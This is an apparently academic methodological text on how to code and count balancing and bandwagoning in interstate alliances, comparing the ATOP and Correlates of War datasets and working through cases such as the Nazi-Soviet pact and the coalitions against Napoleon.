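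Russia's two treaties with France are the clearest case of balancing in the table. In the second, a defence pact, each side promised to defend the other if Germany attacked it or supported an attack on it. ATOP lists both treaties as in force until November 1917, so counting treaties gives two alliances between France and Russia in 1914. Under Small and Singer's rules, the defence pact supersedes the earlier entente, which leaves one alliance. Signorino and Ritter's 1914 score for the pair fits this, since it is 3, the value for a defence pact.

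In 1873, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary agreed to consult one another, forming an entente with three pairs of states. Russia and Germany had already promised to defend each other and, under the same rule, the stronger promise takes precedence, so the entente adds only the two pairs that include Austria-Hungary.

### Renewals, overlaps and large pacts

Governments often sign a new treaty with an existing ally, and the coder has to decide whether to count it as a second alliance. ATOP lists four treaties between Russia and Uzbekistan, which promise defence (1992 and 2005), consultation (1994) and non-aggression (2004). Small and Singer would have counted only the strongest bond between the two states. They also dropped two-member treaties when a larger pact of the same class covered the same states, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact did in Europe.

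For counting balancing, the Correlates of War approach is usually better on this point, because Uzbekistan's four treaties do not amount to four choices of side. But collapsing the treaties can hide a change of policy. In 1992 Russia and Turkmenistan promised to defend each other. Their 2002 treaty, which seems to have replaced the earlier one, includes promises of non-aggression and consultation but not defence. A coder who treats the second treaty as a renewal will miss that Turkmenistan had loosened its tie to Russia.

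Changes in membership cause similar trouble. If a state leaves an alliance and later returns, the Correlates of War membership file lists it twice. ATOP's coders start a new "phase" of an alliance when an amendment changes one of their codes, whether or not a member joined or left. According to peacesciencer's notes on its ATOP data, an alliance's start and end dates may not match those of a particular member.

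The largest distortions come from pacts with many members. An alliance of *n* states contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or *n*(*n* − 1) commitments if the coder counts each direction separately. The Rio Pact, an inter-American defence treaty that had 21 members in Small and Singer's data, is one alliance but 210 pairs and 420 commitments. Suppose a coder classifies the Rio Pact as balancing and 20 two-member treaties as bandwagoning. The balancing rate is 5% (1 of 21) if the coder counts treaties, but 91% (210 of 230) if the coder counts pairs.

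Correlates of War distributes an alliance file that should be directed, meaning that it lists each state's promises to the other separately. This matters when only one of them promised to fight. According to a comment in the code of the R package peacesciencer, the yearly version of this file is not directed, and the data contain duplicates. A coder who adds up the rows could count some commitments twice and miss others.

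### Whether non-aggression pacts belong in the count

States often promise not to attack each other because they have reason to fear an attack. Poland signed non-aggression pacts with both the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany in the 1930s, but its leaders considered neither state an ally. Poland's only major ally for most of the decade was France. If a coder counts all three agreements as alliances, Poland seems to have sided with all three countries.

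ATOP lists the Helsinki Accords of 1975 as a non-aggression agreement. Thirty-five governments signed the accords, including the United States, the Soviet Union and most of their allies, which makes 595 pairs. If a study counts every ATOP entry as an alliance, the two superpowers are therefore allies for the last years of the Cold War. ATOP also lists a 1997 treaty between Russia and Ukraine, with promises of non-aggression and consultation, as still in force when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

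Non-aggression promises have become much more common in Russia's alliances. Miller lists 12 Russian alliances from the second half of the nineteenth century, and none contains a non-aggression promise in ATOP. Of the 61 listed as in force in 2000 or later, 54 contain one. Nineteen of those contain no other promise, including treaties with Belize, Dominica and Paraguay. Only ten of the 61 promise defence, all with other former Soviet republics. Miller suggests that modern Russia uses many of these treaties to manage its ordinary relations with other states. A graph of Russia's alliances would therefore rise steeply over this period, but the rise would not be evidence of more balancing or bandwagoning.

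Correlates of War is also affected, though less. It lists only about a dozen new alliances worldwide after September 2001, mostly ententes and non-aggression pacts. ATOP lists six for Russia alone between then and the end of 2012.

Researchers who study non-aggression pacts have to decide for themselves which agreements count. Yonatan Lupu and Paul Poast used 137 agreements that promised non-aggression but not defence, offence or consultation. Only 29 have "non-aggression" in their titles, and governments negotiated 22 of those between 1919 and 1941. Many of the other 108 are friendship treaties.

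Dropping all such pacts would tend to leave out more of the accommodation than of the balancing. A state that opposes a dangerous power usually signs a defence pact because it needs others to promise to fight, while a state that gives in may need only the power's promise to leave it alone. The best-known omission would be the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939.

In an invented example, ten states face a threatening power. Five sign defence pacts against it, one signs a defence pact with it, and four sign non-aggression pacts with it. The balancing rate is 50% if the coder counts the non-aggression pacts as bandwagoning, and 83% (five of six) if the coder counts only defence pacts. Calling the four states bandwagoners may be wrong, since they promised the threatening power no help and could just as well have been hiding. It is safest to report them as a separate category, so that readers can see how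 much they change the rate.

Defence pacts and ententes can also be a form of hiding. Small and Singer found that 81% of states belonged to at least one alliance in 1965, up from 71% in 1947. Several of the new alliances were African, and they thought the Organization of African Unity had formalized its members' neutrality in the Cold War.

### Findings that changed with the coding

When Leeds and her colleagues introduced ATOP, they repeated Brian Lai and Dan Reiter's study of alliance formation to show how the choice of data could affect past conclusions. Gibler and Sarkees similarly used version 3 of the Correlates of War data to revisit two studies of whether democracies ally with each other. They found that pairs of democracies were less likely than other pairs to be allied from 1816 to 1944, and more likely only after 1945. Reporting one figure for the whole period would hide this reversal.

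The most important change for a count of balancing concerns how often allies keep their promises. Earlier research had suggested that allies join a state in war only about 25% of the time. If that were right, signing a treaty would be poor evidence that a state intended to resist anyone. Leeds, Mitchell and Long, in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, compared what allies did with the specific terms of their treaties. A state that has promised neutrality keeps its promise by staying out of the war, and a state that has promised to fight Germany has no obligation in a war with Japan. By this measure, allies kept their promises about three-quarters of the time.

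In *Unpacking Alliances*, Benson (2012) divided military alliances by purpose, using new data for 1816–2000. Deterrent alliances promise help to a member under attack, while compellent alliances also promise help, with or without conditions, to a member that starts a conflict to change the status quo. Conflict was 249% more likely when a potential attacker belonged to an unconditional compellent alliance. Conditional compellent alliances had no discernible relationship with conflict, a difference that an average over all alliances would have hidden.

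Studies that use ATOP can also reach different results. Williams found no significant relationship between having any defensive ally and being attacked between 1816 and 2014. In 2011, Jesse Johnson and Leeds had found strong evidence that defensive alliances deter attack. They had excluded secret alliances, which cannot deter anyone, and alliances whose terms did not cover the attacker. If only some members had promised to help, they counted the alliance only for the states promised that help. Williams thinks his less precise measure probably explains his result, though the two tests may differ in other ways.

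Those filters suit a study of deterrence better than a count of balancing. A secret alliance deters nobody, but the states that signed it may well have been balancing. The Reinsurance Treaty and the terms of the Franco-Russian alliance were both secret. But the filter for named adversaries is useful for both purposes, since a treaty that applies only to an attack by Germany can hardly be balancing against Britain.

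### What neither dataset contains

Both datasets depend on written agreements, so they miss states that cooperate without one. The United States and Israel have no formal defence treaty, and Miller notes that ATOP shows no alliance of any kind between them from 1991. Similarly, Small and Singer could see that the Soviet Union and North Vietnam were close, but not whether they had signed an alliance.

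Because of this gap, Walt's count can't be reproduced from either dataset. Walt defined an alliance as a "formal or informal arrangement for security cooperation" (quoted by the Atlantic Council). Both datasets would leave out the Quad, in which Australia, India, Japan and the United States cooperate without a security guarantee. They would also leave out Iran's turn to the United States in 1946 and wartime coalitions that formed without an alliance treaty. For example, Egypt and Syria sent troops to the American-led coalition against Iraq in 1990–91, which most scholars would call balancing, but neither had a defence treaty with Washington.

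Most defence cooperation agreements are missing as well. In these agreements, two states arrange to work together on routine military matters such as exercises, arms sales, joint research and defence policy, but neither is obliged to fight for the other. Brandon Kinne published a dataset of them in 2020, and Williams reports that states have signed more than 2,000 since 1980. By comparison, Correlates of War lists 414 alliances over almost two centuries.

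A state that fears its neighbour may sign a defence cooperation agreement with a distant power because it cannot get a full alliance or does not want to provoke the neighbour by seeking one. But governments also sign these agreements to buy weapons or train officers. Their purpose is often unclear, and they would outnumber the alliances in a combined count, so a coder should count them separately. The same applies to strategic partnerships, a flexible form of cooperation that has spread since the 1990s. *Strategic partnerships in alliance politics* (2025) introduced a dataset that distinguishes them from both alliances and alignments.

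Finally, neither dataset covers the period before 1815, so both omit the coalitions against Louis XIV and nearly all of those against Napoleon. Gibler (1998), in *An extension of the correlates of war formal alliance data set, 1648--1815*, filled part of this gap and found that alliance patterns in those years broadly resembled later ones. Levy and Thompson's study of Europe begins in 1495, so Gibler's list cannot be used to check its findings for the years before 1648.

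### Checks for the coder

For most counts of balancing, ATOP is the better starting point, because it shows offensive promises, named adversaries and treaties that states signed in wartime. Correlates of War is more useful for comparison with older studies, most of which used it. Since neither is right for every purpose, a coder should choose the main dataset before seeing the results and then run the count again in several ways:

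1. Use both datasets, limited to the years they share, 1816 to 2012.
2. Count defence pacts alone, then add offensive pacts, and only then the weaker promises.
3. Count each pair of allies once, however many treaties they have signed, and compare the result with a count of treaties.
4. Remove the largest pacts one at a time to see whether a single treaty is driving the result.

If a study found a balancing rate of 70% with ATOP and 68% with Correlates of War, the similarity would be reassuring about how the treaties were coded. But the two results wouldn't be independent, because both datasets draw on many of the same texts and leave out the same informal alignments. Both rates could therefore be wrong in the same direction.

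If the balancing rate is 70% on all alliances and 90% on defence pacts, the coder should find the states responsible for the difference and read their treaties. Some may have signed friendship treaties with no military purpose, and the coder can safely drop those from the count. Others may have promised the threatening power neutrality in return for safety, and dropping those would make balancing look more common than it was.

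## Deciding whom an alliance is aimed at

A dataset such as ATOP can show that two states promised to defend each other in a given year, but treaties seldom name an enemy, so the coder has to infer one. Researchers have used the wording of treaties, measures of national strength, records of past disputes, similarities between states' foreign policies, and the judgement of historians to identify targets, and each method leads to different kinds of mistakes.

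### Enemies named in the treaty

A coder can accept the enemy that a treaty names. This works for the Franco-Russian defence pact, but some treaties name a state that is not the allies' main concern. In February 1950 the Soviet Union and China promised to help each other against an attack by Japan or any state that joined Japan in aggression. Japan was under American occupation and had no army. The two governments were mainly worried about the United States, but a coder who relied on the text would record them as balancing against Japan.

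The rest of a treaty's wording is also little help in identifying its target. *Following the Leader*, a book on how states design alliances, reports that 75% of states pursue the same alliance strategy in any given year, with similar guarantees and similar bodies for coordinating their forces. If governments copy the prevailing model, they may sign nearly identical treaties in response to quite different dangers.

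Some alliances may have no foreign target. Edry, Johnson and Leeds (2021), in *Threats at Home and Abroad*, studied alliances formed between 1946 and 2009 and found that threats from other states led to defence pacts, while threats of civil war led to consultation pacts. Governments also tended to sign neutrality or non-aggression pacts when a domestic conflict was especially likely to draw in other countries. A coder who assigns a foreign enemy to every consultation pact will therefore record some balancing that never happened.

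### The strongest state by measured capability

Under Waltz's definition, the target is the strongest state or coalition, so the coder needs a measure of strength. The usual choice is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which is part of Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* and now covers 1816 to 2022. It is the mean of a state's shares of six world totals:

CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) / 6

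A state that had all the world's people, steel, energy, soldiers and military spending would score 1. The highest score on record is 0.384, for the United States in 1945.

The table compares two invented states, P and Q.

| Share of world total | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 3% |
| Urban population | 14% | 5% |
| Iron and steel production | 5% | 12% |
| Energy consumption | 6% | 11% |
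| Military spending | 5% | 17% |
| Military personnel | 16% | 6% |
| **Sum** | 66% | 54% |
| **CINC (sum / 6)** | 0.11 | 0.09 |

P scores higher on the index, although Q spends more than three times as much on its forces and makes more than twice as much steel. Two of the six indicators measure population, which favours large, poor countries. Miller, in *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, thinks the index suits the nineteenth century, when industry and growing cities determined how large an army a state could field. He finds it less convincing for recent decades, when it ranks Brazil above the United Kingdom.

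The choice of measure can lead two coders who apply the same definition to code an important alliance in opposite ways. In 2016 China had the highest score, followed by the United States and India. By that ranking, Japan's alliance with the United States was balancing against China, the strongest state. By military spending, the United States was the strongest, so Japan was bandwagoning.

A better index would still not show whom a government fears. Russia was not among the top three in 2016, but McCallion notes that NATO's eastern members fear it more than the western members because they are closer. If a coder treated China as everyone's target that year, Poland's membership of NATO would count as balancing against China. Levy and Thompson's separate lists of leading land and sea powers reduce this problem for great powers, but not for a small state with one dangerous neighbour.

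### Past disputes and the chance of losing

Records of past hostility come closer to what a government fears. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, describes how earlier researchers measured the threat between two states by counting their militarised disputes over the previous five or ten years. A militarised dispute is one in which at least one of the states threatened, displayed or used force.

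Jesse Johnson objected to this measure in a 2017 article, *External Threat and Alliance Formation*, because it leaves out the bargaining that precedes a dispute. A state that gives in to every demand may have no disputes with the power it fears most, so the measure is likely to miss powers that states accommodate. Johnson defined threat as the probability that a challenger would win if a dispute broke out. He estimated it by comparing the challenger's capabilities and military spending with those of the state it might attack. He found strong evidence that threatened states seek alliances.

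Campbell considers this an improvement but warns that strength without hostile intentions is "teeth without intent to bite." A measure based only on the chance of winning would rank the United States as the greatest threat to Canada. Johnson's finding also can't support a claim about balancing on its own, because a threatened state that forms an alliance has balanced only if its new ally is not the state that threatens it.

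Dispute records show that two states have quarrelled, but former enemies often ally against a state they fear more. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler 2019) presents a mathematical model of such alliances. In the model, distrust between the allies makes them commit more resources to the conflict and leave less of the work to each other, which raises their chance of success. A coder who sees only the old quarrel could mistake a strong balancing coalition for bandwagoning.

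*If You See a Bandwagon, Is It Really Too Late?* (Carter 2015), a set of slides on doctoral research, combines ATOP with dispute records and measures threat by the aggressor's level of hostility. Only 31 of its 83,107 observations were bandwagoning. Of the seven pairs of states Carter gives as examples, four, including Iraq and Sudan, were pairs of Arab League members, so they may have been allies through a regional pact and not because one had given in to the other. Few historians would describe another pair, Indonesia and Australia, as a weak state and the aggressor it joined.

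In the 2015 analysis, a state's internal stability had no discernible effect on bandwagoning. Carter (*Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, 2022) found that weak states do bandwagon with aggressive neighbours when they face an external threat, especially if they are also in trouble at home. Carter's finding agrees with David's idea of omnibalancing, but assigning different targets to just a few of the 31 cases could change such results.

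### Similar friends and shared interests

A coder can also compare two states' whole sets of allies. If the sets barely overlap, the states may belong to opposing camps, and each is a plausible target of the other's alliances.

But two enemies can look similar because they ignore the same countries, as Germany and Russia did in 1914. Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, proposed correcting for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two states with the agreement that chance would produce:

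kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Miller's data for that year illustrate the correction. They cover 20 European states and count each state as its own ally. Germany and Russia each had ties to four of the 20, with only Italy on both lists. Another 13 states were on neither list, so the lists agreed on 14 states, or 70%. If each list had been four states chosen at random, the two would have agreed on about 68% of states on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

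The corrected score no longer makes Germany and Russia look like friends, but it doesn't show that they were enemies, because two distant countries with unrelated allies could score the same. Using alliances to find the targets of alliances is also circular. If a coder wrongly counts a friendship treaty as an alliance, that treaty will also distort the score used to identify its target.

States may also ally out of shared interests rather than fear. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Sweeney and Fritz, 2004) offers an interest-based explanation of great-power alliances. On such an account, a great power may join the stronger side because the two want similar things, without giving in to a threat or necessarily seeking plunder. A coder who knew only which side was stronger would still record bandwagoning. To separate interests from power, a researcher needs a measure of interests that doesn't come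 from alliances. United Nations votes are one candidate, but they began only in 1946, after most of the classic cases of balancing.

### Alliances that restrain a partner

Historians can find motives that none of these measures would detect. In 1976 Paul Schroeder argued that states had often used alliances to manage their allies. A government worried about a powerful neighbour might sign a treaty with it to gain some influence over its actions. Patricia Weitsman later used "tethering" for alliances that rivals form to keep their hostility under control. Such a treaty looks like bandwagoning because the state has allied with the power that worries it.

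Austria-Hungary joined Germany and Russia in the League of the Three Emperors in 1873, seven years after losing a war to Prussia. Miller notes that its leaders feared what aggressive German nationalism might do to their multinational empire, and he calls the league an alliance with only the pretence of a shared foreign policy. Italy joined Germany and Austria-Hungary in the Triple Alliance of 1882, although many Italians wanted territory that Austria-Hungary ruled. In 1915 Italy went to war against its former ally Austria-Hungary.

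Restraint works because the partner values the alliance. An ally can say that it will not help if its partner starts a war or refuses a reasonable settlement. The partner then has to weigh its ambitions against the loss of support. Bismarck did this with Austria-Hungary in 1888 by publishing the text of their alliance, which showed both Vienna and St Petersburg that Germany had not promised to help with an attack on Russia.

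A coder who suspects restraint should look for evidence such as limits on the promise of help, demands for consultation and attempts to slow the partner down. A bandwagoning state would be more likely to support its partner's expansion or ask for a share of the gains. The distinction can change the count considerably. Suppose that six of ten alliances oppose a feared power and four include it, so the balancing rate is 60%. If two of those four were attempts at restraint and the coder puts them in a separate category, the rate becomes six of eight, or 75%.

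Relying on historians has drawbacks too. They disagree, as they do about Iran in 1946, and hindsight can bias their judgments. Knowing that Italy fought Austria-Hungary in 1915 can lead a historian to conclude that Italy was never sincere in 1882. A coder can limit hindsight bias by using only evidence from before the treaty. The coder can also have a second person assign the targets independently, then report how often the two disagreed.

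### Counting every other partner as balancing

In the Slovak-language article *Aliančné správanie štátov v teórii rovnováhy moci*, Lauer (2017) used a formula to assign targets to 37 states in Europe and South America between 1816 and 1939. For each state in each year, Lauer gave every other state in the region a threat score of up to 1. The state with the region's highest CINC score received 0.5 for strength, and the others received proportionally less. A shared border added 0.25, and the nearness of the two capitals added up to 0.25 more.

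Suppose the strongest state in a region has no border with state X and a fairly distant capital. It scores 0.5 for strength and 0.05 for distance, a total of 0.55. A neighbour with 60% of its strength and the nearest capital scores 0.3 for strength, 0.25 for the shared border and 0.25 for distance, a total of 0.8. The neighbour is therefore X's primary threat, even though it is much weaker.

Lauer recorded bandwagoning when a state allied with its primary threat and balancing when it allied with anyone else. When a state had treaties of both kinds, he went by the stronger promise, and equal promises cancelled out. He did not count a treaty with several members if the threat was one of them. He left out Britain and Brazil because, as the strongest states in their regions, they had no comparable threat to join.

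The result was 896 state-years of balancing and 68 of bandwagoning in a dataset of 2,670. Balancing therefore made up 93% of the state-years in which a state took a side, but only 34% of the total. Lauer then examined which conditions made balancing more likely:

| Condition | Europe | South America |
|---|---|---|
| The state was stronger | More balancing | No clear effect |
| The threat was nearer | More balancing | Less balancing |
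| More potential allies were nearby | More balancing | Less balancing |
| The state was more democratic | Less balancing | Less balancing |
| The year was later | More balancing | More balancing |

In South America, stronger states were also less likely to bandwagon. In Europe, none of these conditions had a clear effect on bandwagoning when Lauer considered them together. He suggests the South American result for potential allies could reflect buck-passing, since a state with many neighbours may expect one of them to confront the threat. These differences are a good reason not to apply a European rate elsewhere.

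The 93% is weaker evidence of balancing than it appears, because Lauer's rule would produce a high rate even if states picked partners at random. In a region of 11 states, each has ten possible partners and only one is its primary threat, so the rule would record a random choice as balancing nine times out of ten. Even a treaty about a river or a royal marriage would count if it contained one of the required military promises and the partner was not the primary threat. The rule may also explain part of the European result for strength, because powerful states may sign more treaties.

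Lauer acknowledges that he could not measure intentions. He compared his list of threats with historical research and found no direct contradictions. This gives some support to his list of dangerous states, but it does not show that a particular treaty was a response to one of them.

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by choosing the threatening powers first and then examining how their neighbours responded. Dylan Motin does this in a book on China and Russia as potential hegemons, and finds that bandwagoning has been rare in contemporary Asia and Europe. Lauer also finds bandwagoning rare, and Motin's finding doesn't depend on treating every other alliance as balancing.

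### Inferring purpose from the pattern of alliances

Campbell (2019), in *Measuring and Assessing Latent Variation in Alliance Design and Objectives*, tried to infer states' reasons for allying from their alliance networks, without assigning targets to the alliances. He used ATOP to build a network of alliances for each year from 1816 to 2002. He then treated each state with at least five allies, together with those allies, as a smaller network. A statistical model grouped these smaller networks by features such as the number of ties, the partners' political systems, the differences in their strength and the age of their alliances.

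The model does not name the groups, so Campbell interpreted them with the help of diplomatic history. He expected four roles:

- Balancers combine their strength to create or defend an international order.
- Aggregators combine their strength for a war they expect.
- Reformers use alliances to promote political or economic change inside member states.
- Consolidators use alliances to strengthen existing political or economic ties.

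He ran the model separately for six periods. For 1816 to 1848, it put Austria and Prussia in a group he labelled Balancers, and the smaller German states in a group of Consolidators. For 1946 to 1991, the United States, most of its main allies and every Warsaw Pact member except Albania were Balancers. After 1991, the largest group was the Reformers, many of them in the Organization of American States.

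Campbell's results support the view that states form alliances for many reasons besides foreign threats, but they are much less useful for identifying whom an alliance is aimed at. The Cold War group puts the United States and the Soviet Union together because their networks looked alike, although each was the other's main opponent. Campbell could not include data on whether the allies had a common enemy, because the model would not run with it. The model also left out Britain, France and Russia in the first period, since none had five allies.

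The result for 1919 to 1945 is the hardest to accept. The model produced only one group, which Campbell labelled Consolidators, for a period that included the Second World War. He conceded that this did not fit the expectation that some states would ally against Germany or prepare for war. Because the method cannot distinguish the alliances of those years by purpose, it should not be used to decide which of them were balancing.

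### Four codings of the Nazi-Soviet pact

Germany and the Soviet Union signed their pact on 23 August 1939, while Soviet officials were still negotiating with Britain and France. In the published text, each promised not to attack the other or help a third state that went to war with it. A secret protocol divided Poland between them and assigned Finland, Estonia and Latvia to the Soviet sphere. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Soviet troops entered from the east on 17 September.

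A coder can classify the Soviet decision in at least four ways, which need different evidence:

| Coding | What the coder needs to show |
|---|---|
| Non-aggression | The published text contains the promise |
| Bandwagoning for gain | Moscow chose Germany largely because it offered territory |
| Buck-passing | Moscow expected Britain and France to bear the cost of fighting Germany |
| Buying time | Moscow expected a German attack and wanted the delay to prepare for it |

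The easiest coding to defend for the 1939 Nazi-Soviet pact is non-aggression, and the published treaty alone supports nothing more. But that coding leaves out the secret protocol, which divided eastern Europe between the two states and which the public did not see until after the war. Anyone coding the pact in 1940 would have had to infer that division from the movements of the two armies.

The protocol is strong evidence for bandwagoning for gain, the category Schweller introduced. Britain and France could not offer Stalin half of Poland. But gaining that territory also moved the Soviet frontier westwards, away from Leningrad and Minsk, so a government that cared only about defence might have wanted it too. To show that gain was the motive, the coder needs records of what Soviet leaders said about the choice before they made it.

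Coding the Nazi-Soviet pact as buck-passing requires evidence of what Moscow expected from the war in the west. Georgi Dimitrov, head of the Communist International, recorded in his diary that on 7 September 1939 Stalin said he saw nothing wrong with the capitalist powers fighting hard and weakening each other. This supports the coding, although Stalin was speaking two weeks after the pact and may have been justifying it.

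Buying time is the hardest motive to establish. The Soviet army grew enormously between 1939 and 1941, but a state that hoped to seize more territory would also have enlarged its army. Moscow also sent grain and oil to Germany, strengthening the country it supposedly expected to attack, and Stalin dismissed warnings of the invasion in 1941. To code the motive as buying time, a coder would need Soviet plans from 1939 that treated the pact as a way to delay a war with Germany.

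The documents fit a mixture of territorial gain and buck-passing better than a simple non-aggression pact or a deliberate delay. Stalin could pursue both aims at once, taking territory while others did the fighting. Recording the Soviet Union's actions in one column and its probable motives in another is therefore safer than using a single label for both.

How a coder interprets the German-Soviet pact of August 1939, and which states the coder includes, can change even a count of three states. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reason to fear Germany, and Britain and France had both promised to defend Poland. If the pact is only a non-aggression agreement and the coder counts only states that took a side, two out of two balanced. The rate is two out of three if the Soviet Union bandwagoned, or if it passed the buck and the coder counts all threatened states. If it was buying time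 to arm, and arming counts as balancing, all three balanced.

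## One period coded several ways: the great powers and Napoleon

Between 1792 and 1815, Austria, Prussia, Russia and Spain repeatedly had to choose whether to fight France, join it or stay out of the conflict. Waltz listed the reaction to Napoleon among his examples of balancing, while Schroeder (1994) found mostly hiding and bandwagoning.

Neither of the standard alliance datasets covers these years, so a coder has to work from diplomatic history. The Correlates of War rule excluding wartime alliances would have removed most of the treaties anyway, because Britain and France were at war for almost the whole period.

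### Fourteen decisions

1. **Prussia, April 1795.** Prussia made peace with France at Basel, left the First Coalition and accepted French occupation of its lands west of the Rhine.
2. **Spain, July 1795.** With French troops in northern Spain, the Spanish government also made peace at Basel and gave up its part of Hispaniola.
3. **Spain, August 1796.** Spain signed an offensive and defensive alliance with France, and by October it was at war with Britain.
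4. **Austria, August 1805.** Austria joined Britain and Russia in the Third Coalition, then invaded Bavaria, a French ally.
5. **Prussia, December 1805.** Prussia had promised Russia in November that it would confront Napoleon, but after his victory at Austerlitz it signed an alliance with him and received Hanover.
6. **Prussia, autumn 1806.** Prussia demanded that French troops leave Germany, went to war and lost its main army at Jena and Auerstedt.
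7. **Russia, July 1807.** After losing the battle of Friedland, Russia made peace and an alliance with France at Tilsit.
8. **Spain, 1808.** Napoleon put his brother Joseph on the Spanish throne, and local governing committees, or juntas, rose against the French and turned to Britain for help.
9. **Austria, April 1809.** Austria attacked again, with British money, and lost at Wagram in July.
10. **Prussia, February 1812.** Prussia promised Napoleon 20,000 men for his invasion of Russia.
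11. **Austria, March 1812.** Austria promised him 30,000.
12. **Russia, summer 1812.** Russia fought the invasion and allied with Britain.
13. **Prussia, February 1813.** After the French retreat from Moscow, Prussia changed sides and allied with Russia.
14. **Austria, August 1813.** Austria declared war on France and joined Russia, Prussia and Britain.

The four great powers of the final coalition renewed their commitment in the Treaty of Chaumont in March 1814. The treaty held the allies together but added no great power to the coalition, so it does not count as a separate decision here.

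### The codes

France is the target in all three columns of the table because it was the strongest state on the continent and the one that most endangered the others. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, puts peak army sizes for 1792–1797 at 749,000 for France, 500,000 for Russia, 313,000 for Austria, 194,000 for Prussia and 120,000 for Britain. France therefore had about 40% of the five powers' soldiers, well above the one-third share at which Levy and Thompson found that continental powers provoked coalitions.

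A state counts as hiding if it leaves the war, or stays out of it, without helping France. In the Schweller column, a state that joined France for gain counts as bandwagoning, and one that only gave in to a threat counts as capitulating, which is Schweller's term. A question mark means another coder could reasonably disagree.

| Decision | Had France just attacked? | Waltz | Walt | Schweller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
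| Prussia 1795 | No | Hides | Hides | Hides |
| Spain 1795 | No | Hides | Hides | Hides |
| Spain 1796 | No | Bandwagons | Bandwagons? | Capitulates? |
| Austria 1805 | No | Balances? | Balances | Balances |
| Prussia 1805 | No | Bandwagons | Bandwagons | Bandwagons? |
| Prussia 1806 | No | Balances? | Balances | Balances |
| Russia 1807 | No | Bandwagons | Bandwagons | Bandwagons? |
| Spain 1808 | Yes | Balances? | Balances? | Balances? |
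| Austria 1809 | No | Balances | Balances | Balances? |
| Prussia 1812 | No | Bandwagons? | Bandwagons | Capitulates |
| Austria 1812 | No | Bandwagons | Bandwagons | Capitulates? |
| Russia 1812 | Yes | Balances | Balances | Balances |
| Prussia 1813 | No | Balances? | Balances | Balances? |
| Austria 1813 | No | Balances? | Balances | Balances? |
| **Balances** | | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Bandwagons** | | 5 | 5 | 2 |
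| **Capitulates** | | – | – | 3 |
| **Hides** | | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Doubtful codes** | | 6 | 2 | 8 |

"Attacked" here means that France had started the war the state was deciding about. France was already fighting Spain in 1795 and Russia in 1807, but those two states were deciding how to leave the war.

Waltz's and Walt's definitions give the same totals for this period because the strongest state was also the most threatening, so we can't use it to tell which of them was right.

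Most of the doubts in the Waltz column come from his wording. He compared coalitions, and France was stronger than any single opponent but not stronger than all of them combined. On the figures for the 1790s, Britain, Russia and Austria together had 933,000 men, so Austria joined the larger side in 1805. Prussia also joined a side that was larger on paper in 1806, but the margin was so small that France's allies could have closed it. By 1813 Napoleon had lost most of the army he took to Russia. A coder who follows Waltz's wording literally could change all four of those decisions to bandwagoning and cut the balancing total from seven to three. Bandwagoning would be a strange description of Austria's choice in 1805, since its Russian allies were still weeks away when the French surrounded an Austrian army at Ulm.

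Prussia in 1812 is also a doubtful case because, with French garrisons holding several of its fortresses, it hardly meets Waltz's condition that a state be free to choose.

Walt's column has fewer question marks, and the important one is Spain in 1796. France had just beaten Spain, but the British navy could cut Spain off from its American empire. If the Spanish government thought Britain was the greater danger, its alliance with France was balancing, and Walt's totals become eight and four.

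Schweller's column is the hardest to fill because it depends on motives. Prussia got Hanover in 1805 and Russia got a piece of Prussian Poland in 1807, which looks like profit, but both were dealing with an army that had just won a crushing victory. In 1809 Austria wanted back the lands it had lost in 1805, which doesn't fit neatly with Schweller's description of balancing as protecting what a state already has. The two decisions of 1813 may be cases of piling on, his term for joining a winning coalition that defends the established order. He listed these four states among the bandwagoners of the Napoleonic wars, so a coder who follows his examples rather than his terms would change the three capitulations back to bandwagoning.

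Spain in 1808 is hard to code because King Joseph's government sided with France while the juntas opposed it, so a study has to decide which of them counts as "Spain." Hennessy, in *Spain's Invisible Army*, calls the Spanish resistance the dramatic exception in an empire that local elites and populations broadly accepted. Revolts elsewhere between 1805 and 1812 were mostly local.

### How the total moves

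The next table uses Walt's codes and leaves the doubtful ones as they are.

| What the coder counts | Balancing | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All fourteen decisions | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| Only decisions to take a side | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Leaving out resistance after a French attack | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Leaving out peace or alliance after a defeat by France | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| Leaving out both | 5 of 6 | 83% |
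| Only decisions before 1813 | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Only decisions before 1813, leaving out resistance after an attack | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| The final coalition, one entry per state | 4 of 4 | 100% |

If a study counts only the final coalition, all four states count as balancing, since all were fighting France by the autumn of 1813. This method leaves out every earlier peace and alliance. Two of the four, Spain and Russia, had gone to war because French troops were in their countries.

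Vasquez's minimum standard for balancing, that a state must move to check the challenger in preference to other strategies, is a good reason to leave out Spain and Russia. Russia is harder to exclude because it had allied with Sweden in April 1812, two months before the invasion. A coder who counts Russia as balancing gets 6 of 13, or 46%. A coder who instead counts both cases as occasions when a state could have balanced earlier but did not gets 5 of 14, or 36%.

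There is an equally good argument for excluding some of the bandwagoning, since a state that accepts whatever terms the victor sets has not meaningfully chosen a side. Six of the fourteen decisions followed a defeat by France, if Prussia's losses on the Rhine before 1795 count as one, and none of the six was balancing. Dropping them raises the balancing rate to 88%. Coders who exclude only forced resistance will therefore find that states seldom balance, while those who exclude only forced submission will find that they nearly always do. Excluding both leaves only six decisions, too few to support a firm conclusion.

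Defeat did not always keep Austria from fighting France again, however. France beat Austria in 1797, 1800, 1805 and 1809, yet Austria returned to war in 1805, 1809 and 1813. A coder who excuses Austria's 1812 alliance with France because of the defeat at Wagram in 1809 has to explain why the defeat at Austerlitz in 1805 did not keep Austria at peace in 1809.

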